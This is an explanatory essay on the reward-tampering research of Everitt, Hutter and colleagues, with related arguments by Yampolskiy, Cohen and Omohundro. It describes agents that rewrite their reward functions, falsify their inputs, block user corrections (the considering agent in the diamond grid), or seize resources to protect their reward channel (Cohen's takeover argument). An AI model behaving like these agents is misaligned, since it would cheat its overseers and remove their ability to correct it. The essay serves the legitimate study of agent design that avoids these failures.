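# Reward tampering as a problem of agent design: Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna's causal analysis

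## The argument that capable agents will seize their own reward

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions earn it a high score. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) asked when such a program would gain by interfering with the score. The team, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, first circulated the paper in 2019, when the dispute over whether agents would do this was about a decade old. One camp expected any sufficiently capable agent to take control of its reward and neglect its task, while the other thought a rational agent would see no point in doing so.

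### How reward reaches the agent

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation of the world and a number called the reward. It learns from past steps how its actions affect later rewards, and it picks the actions it expects to bring the largest total reward.

A person who wants a car to reach an address, or a social media feed to show useful posts, has to build an apparatus that turns facts about the world into a number for the agent to maximise. Everitt and colleagues call this apparatus the reward process. Its central part is the implemented reward function, usually a computer program, which calculates the number from information about the world. The process also includes the sensors that supply this information and, often, a way for the user to correct the function later. Its output is the observed reward. The intended reward function is the one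 that would encourage the task the user wants done, though perhaps nobody has ever written it down.

Observed reward can differ from intended reward even when the agent doesn't interfere with anything. If the reward function gives points for the wrong thing, an agent can collect them without changing the function. This is one form of reward hacking, which means getting unintended reward by any route. Tampering is the narrower case in which the agent acts on the reward process itself. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, those algorithms already tamper with the people who supply their reward.

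### Rats, Eurisko and counterfeit reward

Wireheading, an older and looser term for an agent stimulating its own reward directly, comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in a reward area of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that delivered a small current. According to the computer scientist Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the rats pressed the lever without rest and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. They lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. Yampolskiy compares this with forging money, which produces a measure of the value of goods and services without producing the goods or services themselves.

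Machine examples were rare when Yampolskiy wrote. Both historical cases in the survey come from one program, Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields and which could alter its own heuristics and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules of judgment so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. In the other case, Eurisko rated each of its rules by how often the rule had contributed to a good result. One rule raised its own rating by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, and it did nothing else.

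Nothing in these accounts suggests that Eurisko foresaw what the changes would do, so they are weak evidence about a machine that plans. They do show that an ordinary search for high scores can lead a program to alter its own scorekeeping if it is able to write to it.

Yampolskiy expects capable systems to seize their own reward sooner. He argues that a system rewarded by the press of a button will learn to imitate the press in its own circuitry or to hijack whatever part of its surroundings presses the button. Such a system could be dangerous rather than idle. Yampolskiy describes one that subdues or kills people because they might interrupt its reward, and another that converts matter into memory to store an ever larger reward number.

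One remedy is to hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function so that the agent can't reach it. Lenat did something like this with Eurisko by separating the reward function's code from the code the program could modify. Yampolskiy thinks the remedy will probably work for early systems and for any below human level, but will backfire against a superintelligence. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted one. It is also likely to break the security or get a third party to break it. If it discovers that its designers restricted it on purpose, it may try to influence them. Allowing only temporary edits to the function doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can make one after another.

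The argument is a good case against relying on security measures to stop a capable agent from tampering with its reward, but a weaker case that the agent will want to get around them, because the scenarios about hacking and manipulating designers assume that it already wants to.

### The message and what it refers to

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why a capable agent might want to seize its own reward. Marcus Hutter also co-wrote the reward tampering paper, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. The argument concerns an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. The people in charge send a high reward to signal that something about the world pleases them, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself.

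Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives them as its reward. Because the box is never wrong, this setup removes the difficulty of specifying a good objective. After a while the agent has two explanations of its past rewards. One, which Cohen calls the distal model, equates reward with the number on the box, while the proximal model equates it with the number the camera captures. Both fit the past rewards perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

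The danger depends on six assumptions, which Cohen went through one at a time in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's illustration is an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well it has to guess early on what earns points in this game, and then check.
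2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the price. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. A chess program probably does have such a bias. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is much simpler than a theory that includes planet Earth and a computer on which the game is running. An agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers gets the proximal model almost for free.
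4. Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake. This fails for a myopic agent, one that cares only about its next few rewards.
5. The agent's range of actions is rich enough that some sequence of them would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the experiment. It places a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and its reward matches the number on the paper. The agent's own evidence now refutes the distal model. Because every reward reaches the agent through the channel, no experiment can refute the hypothesis that the channel determines reward.

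One of the interviewers suggested fixing this by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the correction is itself a signal. If the operator presses a button to mark a reward as false, the proximal model becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which is slightly more complicated but fits the data just as well. Cohen allowed that enough such corrections might make the proximal model too cumbersome for an agent ever to consider, and wanted someone to investigate this.

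Under the remaining two assumptions, tampering leads to catastrophe. An agent with a long horizon that has settled on the camera can always do more to secure its reward. In the interview, Cohen imagined it raising its probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans all threaten the camera, and that more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. People would then be competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth.

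Cohen does not expect small, visible acts of tampering to come first, because people would switch the agent off and it would lose reward over the long run. The theory is therefore hard to test, since it predicts good behaviour from an agent that cannot yet stop people from switching it off. It is easier to question the assumptions. The argument probably depends most on the assumption about bias towards the distal model, and how well that assumption holds varies with the task and with how the reward arrives. Cohen and Hutter urge researchers to design advanced agents that violate one or more of the six assumptions.

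### Why a rational agent might refuse

By the time Yampolskiy was writing, most researchers who had considered the matter held the opposite view, that an agent able to predict the consequences of changing itself will avoid wireheading. The survey quotes several of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want to kill people now and can foresee that he probably would after taking the pill. Similarly, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code, may rewrite its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes for it, only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

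Steve Omohundro describes a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win, which it tracks with a counter in memory. Incrementing the counter without playing would be the analogue of the rat pressing its lever. But before acting, the machine forecasts the result using a model of the world that includes itself. It predicts that if it spends its time incrementing the counter, it will win fewer games. That makes the plan a bad one by the machine's own utility, and Omohundro concludes that the machine will work hard to prevent that outcome.

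Daniel Dewey extends the reasoning from the utility function to the sensors. An agent that tampers with its own sensors leaves evidence in its history of observations and actions. A well-designed utility function would take that evidence into account and disregard the sensor readings, so the agent would gain nothing by tampering. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) offers a proof that agents will not choose to modify their utility functions "under some usual assumptions". All these arguments share a rule that Everitt and colleagues later named current-reward-function optimisation, under which the agent judges every predicted future by its current standard.

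This camp accepted that the rule had exceptions, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists three. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by assigning value to the time during which the stored function is zero. It might take up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting an unused part. Or an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and show it to its opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds agents under duress, such as a defeated military system that accepts altered goals to avoid destruction.

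Omohundro made a much larger qualification in the same talk, saying that whether an AI system will wirehead depends "very critically" on the formulation of its utility function. If the chess machine is instructed to make the register of wins as large as possible, incrementing the register is its best available action. The danger disappears only when the utility function is about games of chess and the machine's model represents chess and winning correctly.

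An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is like the machine that maximises the register. In notation that Hibbard takes from earlier work, the agent's utility for a history of interactions *h* is *u(h) = r*, where *r* is the reward in the latest observation. The formula does not include the state of the world, and Hibbard reports Dewey as arguing that reinforcement-learning agents will alter their environments to get reward whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. Dewey expected one kind of agent to leave its utility function alone and another kind to go after its reward, and these expectations are consistent.

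### Two objections from Yampolskiy

Yampolskiy was not persuaded by the consensus, because Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, whereas a real agent has to estimate the effects of changing its reward function in a world too complicated to compute. Suppose the agent predicts these effects correctly 99 per cent of the time, which would be superhuman. If the errors are independent, the chance of making *n* modifications without one is 0.99ⁿ, which is about a half after 69 modifications and below one per cent after 459. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions per second, and infers that it will go wrong as soon as someone turns it on.

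That last step is weak. Few of those trillions of decisions would be about editing the reward function, and an agent that knows how unreliable its forecasts are has a strong reason to leave the function alone. An agent that keeps improving the rest of its code may still damage its goals by accident, but the agent itself would consider this a mistake. Better engineering might make such accidents rarer, and the risk of them gives the agent no motive to seek out its reward mechanism.

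The other objection does concern motive. Yampolskiy suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design may realise that, whatever its reward function tells it to do, its overall goal is to fulfil goals in general. It could then exchange a hard goal for an easy one and collect the reward. But it is hard to say by what standard the exchange would be an improvement. Omohundro's chess machine could understand that it is a goal-fulfilling device and still predict that the exchange would lead to fewer wins. The exchange is attractive only to an agent that already aims for a high score from whichever reward function is installed. Yampolskiy makes this point about the simple reinforcement agents of the time, which "do wirehead" because they care only about the reward signal.

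Everitt and colleagues open with the old question of whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal, then replace it with a question about design, namely which objectives make tampering an instrumental goal. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it optimises. Covering the camera meets both conditions for the agent with the magic box. Omohundro's machine can increment its counter, but doing so wins it no games, so the second condition fails however intelligent the machine becomes.

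## Tampering with the reward function, and agents that judge by the current one

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter posted the first version of the reward tampering paper in August 2019. It divided tampering into three kinds, in which the agent interferes with the reward function, the feedback that trains the function, or the information the function receives. By the final version, in March 2021, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna had joined as authors, and the paper treated feedback tampering as part of reward function tampering. The philosophy journal Synthese published the paper with these two kinds in November 2021.

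The two remaining categories are reward function tampering, which changes the implemented reward function or the feedback that updates it, and input tampering, which leaves the function alone and feeds it false information about the world. Two of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical examples are reward function tampering. In the first, an agent that receives software updates from its manufacturer over a wireless link might write its own update, replacing the reward function with one that always returns the maximum. In the second, a user trains a robot by pressing a button on its head, and the robot learns to bang its head against a wall. The false button presses change what the robot's reward function rewards. A self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination is tampering with the input, because the rule that arrival earns reward hasn't changed.

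Gaming a bad reward function is different from tampering with it. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle through the same few targets for points, when its designers wanted it to win the race. The scoring worked as written. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and an agent that used the bug to rewrite its score would be tampering. A better scoring rule would have fixed the problem in CoastRunners, but it wouldn't help in Super Mario because the agent could overwrite that rule too.

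### Reading a causal influence diagram

To find out which agents have a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for events in the world and diamonds for the rewards the agent maximises. A solid arrow into a circle or diamond shows what can affect that event or reward. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

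Influencing an event X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point forwards, from a decision to a reward. The agent can affect X only if a chain leads to it from a decision, and can gain by doing so only if a chain continues from X to a reward.

A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, but it can't prove that the agent has one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. It doesn't give the size of the effect or whether it is good or bad for the agent. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent has nothing to gain from tampering with it, even though the diagram's arrows are the same.

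The paper's diagrams start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the world is in some state, the agent acts, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Everitt and colleagues split the state into Θ<sub>t</sub>, the setting of the implemented reward function at step *t*, and S<sub>t</sub>, which is everything else. The observed reward is R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>), and the agent's actions can change both parts of the state.

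Two kinds of path now lead from the first action to the next reward. Along A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent changes the world and the reward function scores the result, which is how the user wants the agent to earn its reward. Along A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, the agent changes how the function scores the world. Because this second path exists, Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 1). They write "may" because of the limits of the test.

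### One change in the formula

Let *k* be the present step and *m* the last one. A standard agent chooses the policy, or rule for acting, with the largest expected value of

Σ R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>), summed from *t* = *k* to *m*.

Under current-reward-function optimisation it maximises

Σ R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>), summed over the same steps.

Only the subscript on Θ is different. The agent predicts the states that each policy would lead to, scores those states with the current reward function, and adds up the scores. The agent might well score higher if the current function gave more reward, but Θ<sub>k</sub> already has its value when the agent acts. No arrow therefore runs from the action to Θ<sub>k</sub>, and the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ is no longer in the diagram.

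For this to work, the agent needs what the paper calls query access, the ability to find out what reward the current function would give to a state it has only imagined. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, illustrate this with a grid modelled on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the player can push around the words that set the rules. The designers give the agent query access by telling it how the words describe the reward function.

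Planning with a model of the world does not by itself keep an agent from tampering with its reward function. Many planning agents learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent happens a couple of times to use a switch that makes its reward function give higher rewards, a good model will learn that the switch raises reward, and the agent will start to prefer plans that use it. An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function has no such reason to use the switch, because that function scores the predicted state of the world and gives nothing extra for a function that would give higher rewards later.

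The idea predates 2019. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compared three agents that can rewrite their own utility functions or policies at any step. The agent it calls hedonistic scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes each step count γ times as much as the one before, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The agent can reach this limit by installing a utility function that always returns 1, whatever else it does. In the paper's example, a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface finds that it can also send a command that resets its utility function, so it can get maximum utility without winning another game.

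A realistic agent, as they call it, evaluates the future by its current utility function and foresees that a new function would change its later actions. It leaves the function alone for the same reason that Omohundro's chess machine doesn't inflate its count of wins. Hibbard had proved that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Under the stronger 2016 theorem, if the agent starts from any optimal policy, every policy it changes to will also act optimally by the original utility function.

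The third agent also uses its current function, but it plans as if its later actions will follow its current policy, however it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues called this agent ignorant and considered it faulty, because it is indifferent to self-modification and might damage itself by accident. They concluded that self-modification is harmless only for the realistic agent. The later paper describes this indifference as a possible advantage.

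### Planning for a changed self

An agent that always follows its current reward function can end up undoing its own work. Suppose the function at first rewards both rocks and diamonds, and later only diamonds. The agent may carry rocks into the goal area and then carry them out to make room. This is called time inconsistency, and the designer has to choose whether the agent should take it into account when planning.

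The time-inconsistency-considering agent allows for changes to its reward function. It plans backwards from the last step to the present, working out what it would do at each step under each possible reward function. It scores its present options by the current function, but expects its later selves to follow whatever function they have. The diagram for this agent contains the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, which represents Omohundro's argument for goal preservation. The present action can change the next reward function, which changes the next action, which changes a state that the agent scores by its present function. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its reward function as it is (Claim 2).

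This is useful if the threat comes from accidents or hackers, but it is a drawback if the reward function is wrong and the user wants to correct it.

The time-inconsistency-ignoring agent plans as if it will serve its current reward function at every later step. That assumption is false, so Everitt and colleagues draw one diagram of the world and another of the assumptions behind the agent's choice. In the second diagram, the next reward function doesn't affect the next action, so the arrow between them can be removed. No path then leads from Θ₂ to any reward, and the agent therefore has no reason to change its future reward function or to preserve it (Claim 3).

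As the 2016 paper points out, an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still choose its actions by a formula that leaves out the consequences of self-modification. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore time inconsistency, since it estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the best-looking actions will follow. SARSA learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, so it may naturally take time inconsistency into account. A designer who wants an agent that ignores time inconsistency would have to make sure that training doesn't produce one that considers it.

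### What the third claim assumes

Claim 3 depends on the absence of a path in the causal diagram, so it can fail if the real world has even one causal link that the diagram omits. It requires three assumptions about the reward function.

The reward function has to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own behaviour. This condition fails in open-source game theory, which studies programs that read each other's code before they interact. An agent might have to change its reward function to get a good contract, and the contract could be worth having even by the old function's standard.

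The reward function has to be *uninformative*, meaning that the agent can't learn anything useful about the world from its settings. Suppose the user stops rewarding diamonds from one mine after learning that the mine is about to collapse. The agent can use the new setting as a warning even if it cares only about its old objective. This gives it a reason to influence the reward function to learn more from it.

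Rewards also have to be *state-based*, meaning that the current function must score the state of the world regardless of what the reward function will be by then. Omohundro's utility function that assigns value to the time during which the stored function is zero breaks this condition. An agent with that function would gain by tampering even if it judged everything by its current function.

Claims 1 and 2 depend less on the assumptions, because adding arrows to a diagram never removes an existing path. A considering agent may want to preserve its reward function whether or not the assumptions hold. Claim 2 needs them only to show that preservation is the agent's *only* reason for influencing the function. The 2016 proofs use a similar assumption, that neither the agent's predictions about the world nor its utilities depend on its self-modifications. A designer could drop part of that assumption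 by writing a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. Everitt and colleagues thought this unnecessary for the realistic agent and possibly harmful, since some modifications, such as faster code, are useful.

### One diamond and two rocks

The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. The implemented function is

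Θ<sub>diamond</sub> × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ<sub>rock</sub> × (rocks in the goal area),

where each parameter is either +1 or −1.

In this illustration, the agent has time to move all the objects, one diamond and two rocks, and the reward counts once, at the end. In the first case, the reward function starts out correct, with Θ<sub>rock</sub> = −1, but the agent can change that parameter to +1 by stepping on a tile. In the second case, someone has set Θ<sub>rock</sub> to +1 by mistake. The user will correct it before any object reaches the goal unless the agent blocks the correction, which it can do without penalty.

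| Function at the start | Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Standard | Flips Θ<sub>rock</sub>, moves everything | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Right | Considering | Leaves Θ<sub>rock</sub> alone, moves the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Ignoring | Moves the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Standard | Blocks the correction, moves everything | 3 | −1 |
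| Wrong | Considering | Blocks the correction, moves everything | 3 | −1 |
| Wrong | Ignoring | Lets the correction happen, moves the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The considering agent does well only if the reward function is correct from the start. If the function is wrong, the agent protects it just as firmly and ends up with the same score as the standard agent.

The ignoring agent has the best results in the table, but both good results depend partly on luck. The agent doesn't try to change its reward function, but it has no reason to avoid the tile either. If the tile lies on the shortest way to the diamond, the agent will walk over it. From then on its current function rewards rocks, so it collects them too, for an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1. In the second case, if the user's connection is broken, the agent has no reason to repair it, even if it easily could. The correction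 then never arrives, and the agent again moves everything.

Everitt and colleagues describe a worse case. An agent earns reward for every diamond produced and can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It correctly predicts that its user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change the reward function after that. It starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards diamonds without limit. The agent doesn't resist when the user changes the function, but by then neither the agent nor the user can stop the process.

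Everitt and colleagues called this weak corrigibility in the first version of the paper. The agent tolerates correction, but doesn't maintain the user's ability to correct it or avoid actions the user may want to reverse. A designer can add some of the missing behavior by hand. In the grid, a penalty for stepping on the tile would work, but they leave open whether anyone can write such penalties reliably for a complicated environment. Uninfluenceable learning, another of their designs, is meant by contrast to give the agent its own reason to want the user's feedback.

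### An objection about labels

Readers discussed the paper on an online AI alignment forum in August 2019, and some found its ideas familiar. One said the central idea had been around for at least a decade. Everitt agreed that the solutions were old, but said the explanations were scattered across papers that used different formalisms. He thought one of the most useful insights was that each problem corresponds to an unwanted path in a diagram, and that nearly every solution removes that path.

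A more pointed comment was that the paper had solved only the "easy" problem of wireheading. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, distinguishes the easy problem from a hard one in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The easy problem arises when an agent tries to predict and maximise the output of a reward-giving system, and Demski's remedy is to let the agent assess its plans with the current utility function. The hard problem is to make an agent serve a human. This requires a definition of how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to.

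Everitt accepted the comparison, matching the easy problem to reward function tampering and the hard one to feedback tampering. He was using the old three-category scheme; after the merger, "reward function tampering" covers parts of both problems. Claim 3 partly addresses the hard problem, since an ignoring agent has no reason to manipulate the feedback that will shape its later reward functions, but this doesn't guarantee that the feedback will lead to the intended reward function.

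Another reader worried that the diagrams were too tidy because they give influence on the reward function its own node and arrows. In the real world, the actions that affect an agent's goals are a messy, unlabeled subset of everything it can do. Everitt replied that the labels are for the analyst. The agent chooses from ordinary actions that change the environment, and the method needs only query access to the reward function.

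An agent that judges plans by its current reward function does not have to recognise tampering. It simulates every policy in the same way, including those that involve tampering, and scores the results with the function in place now. A plan to rewrite the reward function therefore does not score higher because of the rewrite itself.

But query access brings back some of the difficulty. For a modifiable reward function, the first version of the paper explains query access as telling the agent how the full state divides into S and Θ, a distinction the method doesn't need, according to the reply. Somebody has to decide what the function scores and describe it in terms that match the agent's picture of the world. This seems manageable if the reward function is a program on a known computer, because the designer can keep a copy and run it on the states the agent predicts. It is much harder if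 the reward comes from a person's judgment. Nobody can ask a user to rate every future that a planner considers, and the user's moods and opinions are part of both the world the agent is predicting and the process that sets its reward. So I think the reply is a good answer for reward functions that exist as code, which is roughly what Demski's easy problem covers.

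## Learning the intended reward, and guarding against false inputs

When reward comes from a person's judgment, the current reward function is only the latest guess at what the person wants, and it will probably be corrected again. The time-inconsistency-ignoring agent accepts corrections but plans as if none will come, so it can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The time-inconsistency-considering agent expects corrections and may try to block them. Everitt and colleagues therefore looked for an agent that plans for corrections and has no reason to resist them.

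Everitt and colleagues treat the series of corrections as a learning process that turns the user's data, such as ratings, demonstrations or direct edits, into a reward function. The agent tries to do well by the function it will eventually learn, so later corrections matter to it now. But such an agent might also try to learn a function that is easy to satisfy. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues want the expected result of the learning process to be the same whatever the agent does. They call such a process uninfluenceable, a term they take from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), where it had a stricter meaning.

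### A child asks for career advice

In Armstrong and colleagues' running example, a child chooses between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the first gives a reward of 10 and the second gives 1. The child asks one parent, and the parent's answer determines which function the child will have.

Suppose the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know what they will say. Asking either parent then reveals a fact the child can't change, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable.

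In an intermediate case, all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the child can't shift the expected result and the process is unriggable. The child still has some influence, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on whom the child asks.

Formally, let μ be the environment and *h* a complete history of actions and observations. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

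P(R | *h*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | μ) P(μ | *h*).

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about μ, but not the rule. No such rule exists for the intermediate case. In a world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker function, so the rule would have to give that function probability 1. A child who asks the father in the same world becomes certain of the doctor function, so the rule would have to give the banker function probability 0.

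Everitt and colleagues state the condition in words as an expected result that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Armstrong and colleagues call this unriggability, and it is too weak. Suppose a chess agent plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Both of Everitt and colleagues' designs, however, meet a stricter condition.

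A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process will lead to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

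### The intended reward as a hidden fact

Everitt and colleagues' first design is direct learning. The agent is scored by the intended reward function itself, Θ<sub>*</sub>, which it never observes. It starts with a prior, a probability for each function the user might have in mind, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive:

P(Θ<sub>*</sub> | data) ∝ P(Θ<sub>*</sub>) × P(data | Θ<sub>*</sub>, actions).

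The agent can't, by definition, tamper with Θ<sub>*</sub>. It can affect the data, but every path from the data to a reward in the causal diagram goes through the agent's own later actions, so the data are useful only for choosing those actions well. The agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended reward function (Claim 4). This claim depends on the same three assumptions as the earlier claims, applied to the user's data.

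In the paper's rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks, and the user corrects it when the agent steps on the user's square. A direct learner that trusts the user goes to that square as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. It would not learn from a source it did not trust.

Suppose the agent thinks a rock is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Its present best guess is that the rock is worth 0, and by that guess a visit to the user adds nothing. But if it visits, it will move the rock only when the answer is +1, so the visit is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and the agent makes the trip. To get this result, the agent has to evaluate each possible future using what it would have learned in that future. Everitt and colleagues warn programmers against the tempting shortcut of scoring every future by the best guess so far, which would produce an ignoring agent.

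The weak point is the likelihood, P(data | Θ<sub>*</sub>, actions), which describes how a user with given wishes would behave. The agent can't learn it from experience because it never observes Θ<sub>*</sub> or the resulting rewards, so the designer has to supply it along with the prior. One proposal derives it by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally to get the task done, but that assumption doesn't describe data the agent has corrupted. A wrong likelihood can also lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

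Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that a naive likelihood can fail. Their simplest learner treats each reward as the true utility of the current state, so if it jams its reward sensor at 1, it infers that a state with a jammed sensor has a utility of 1. They prove that this learner values every action exactly as a standard reinforcement-learning agent does.

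Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which two predictions of the next reward agree, one from the agent's model of the world and one from its beliefs about the utility function. An agent about to jam its sensor is certain the sensor will report a reward of 1 but unsure whether the resulting state is good, so the rule forbids the action. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change your expectation of finding milk, though seeing some should. They left open how to choose a prior that reliably makes the two predictions agree when the sensor is working.

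The two research groups' formalisms are more similar than they look. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) translates between them by treating the user's intended reward function as part of the unknown environment, so that direct learning becomes ordinary learning about the world. Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on causal influence diagrams, suggested in a comment that an uninfluenceable process resembles one where the data have no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while unriggability requires only that the average effect be zero. In the intermediate career case, the choice of parent matters in half of the possible worlds, but the effects cancel out.

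### The reward function that would have been

The second design uses what the user would have done if the agent had behaved differently, so it doesn't require a specified likelihood. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour can write one and put it there. If the agent is instead told to maximise the function that *would have been* in the envelope if nobody had switched it on, it can still write its own message, but the message gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

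In Everitt and colleagues' version, the designer chooses a fixed safe policy that should have little influence on the user. The agent predicts which reward function would have resulted from following that policy, and uses that function to score what actually happens. Under the three assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one (Claim 5). In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can infer that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

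Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea with Q-learning on a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step gives a reward of -0.1. A standard agent that asks neither parent gives each reward function half the weight. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to go straight to the mother, so Armstrong and colleagues count her answer as correct.

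| What the agent expects of the parents | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
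| They agree, on either answer | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent takes four extra steps to get an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because either parent's answer would leave it with the function that gives less reward. The counterfactual agent does better partly because the experiment defines its source as the right one, but the standard agent's refusal to ask would be a failure by any reasonable measure.

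The counterfactual design works only if the agent can learn how the user makes corrections and the user would make them the same way in the imagined world as in the actual one. Even then, the agent may ignore a real correction that the safe policy would not have prompted. This looks like a serious drawback. Armstrong and colleagues value human feedback because people can correct the reward function when an agent discovers an exploit, but a safe policy might never discover the exploit and so never prompt the correction.

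Both designs can require a lot of computation. Both also give the agent a reason to seek information, which the ignoring agent doesn't have. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more.

Everitt et al. propose combining the approaches in an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. The agent plans for corrections made within the process and has no reason to stop the user from replacing it. If the learning goes wrong, the user can install a process that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary ignoring agent.

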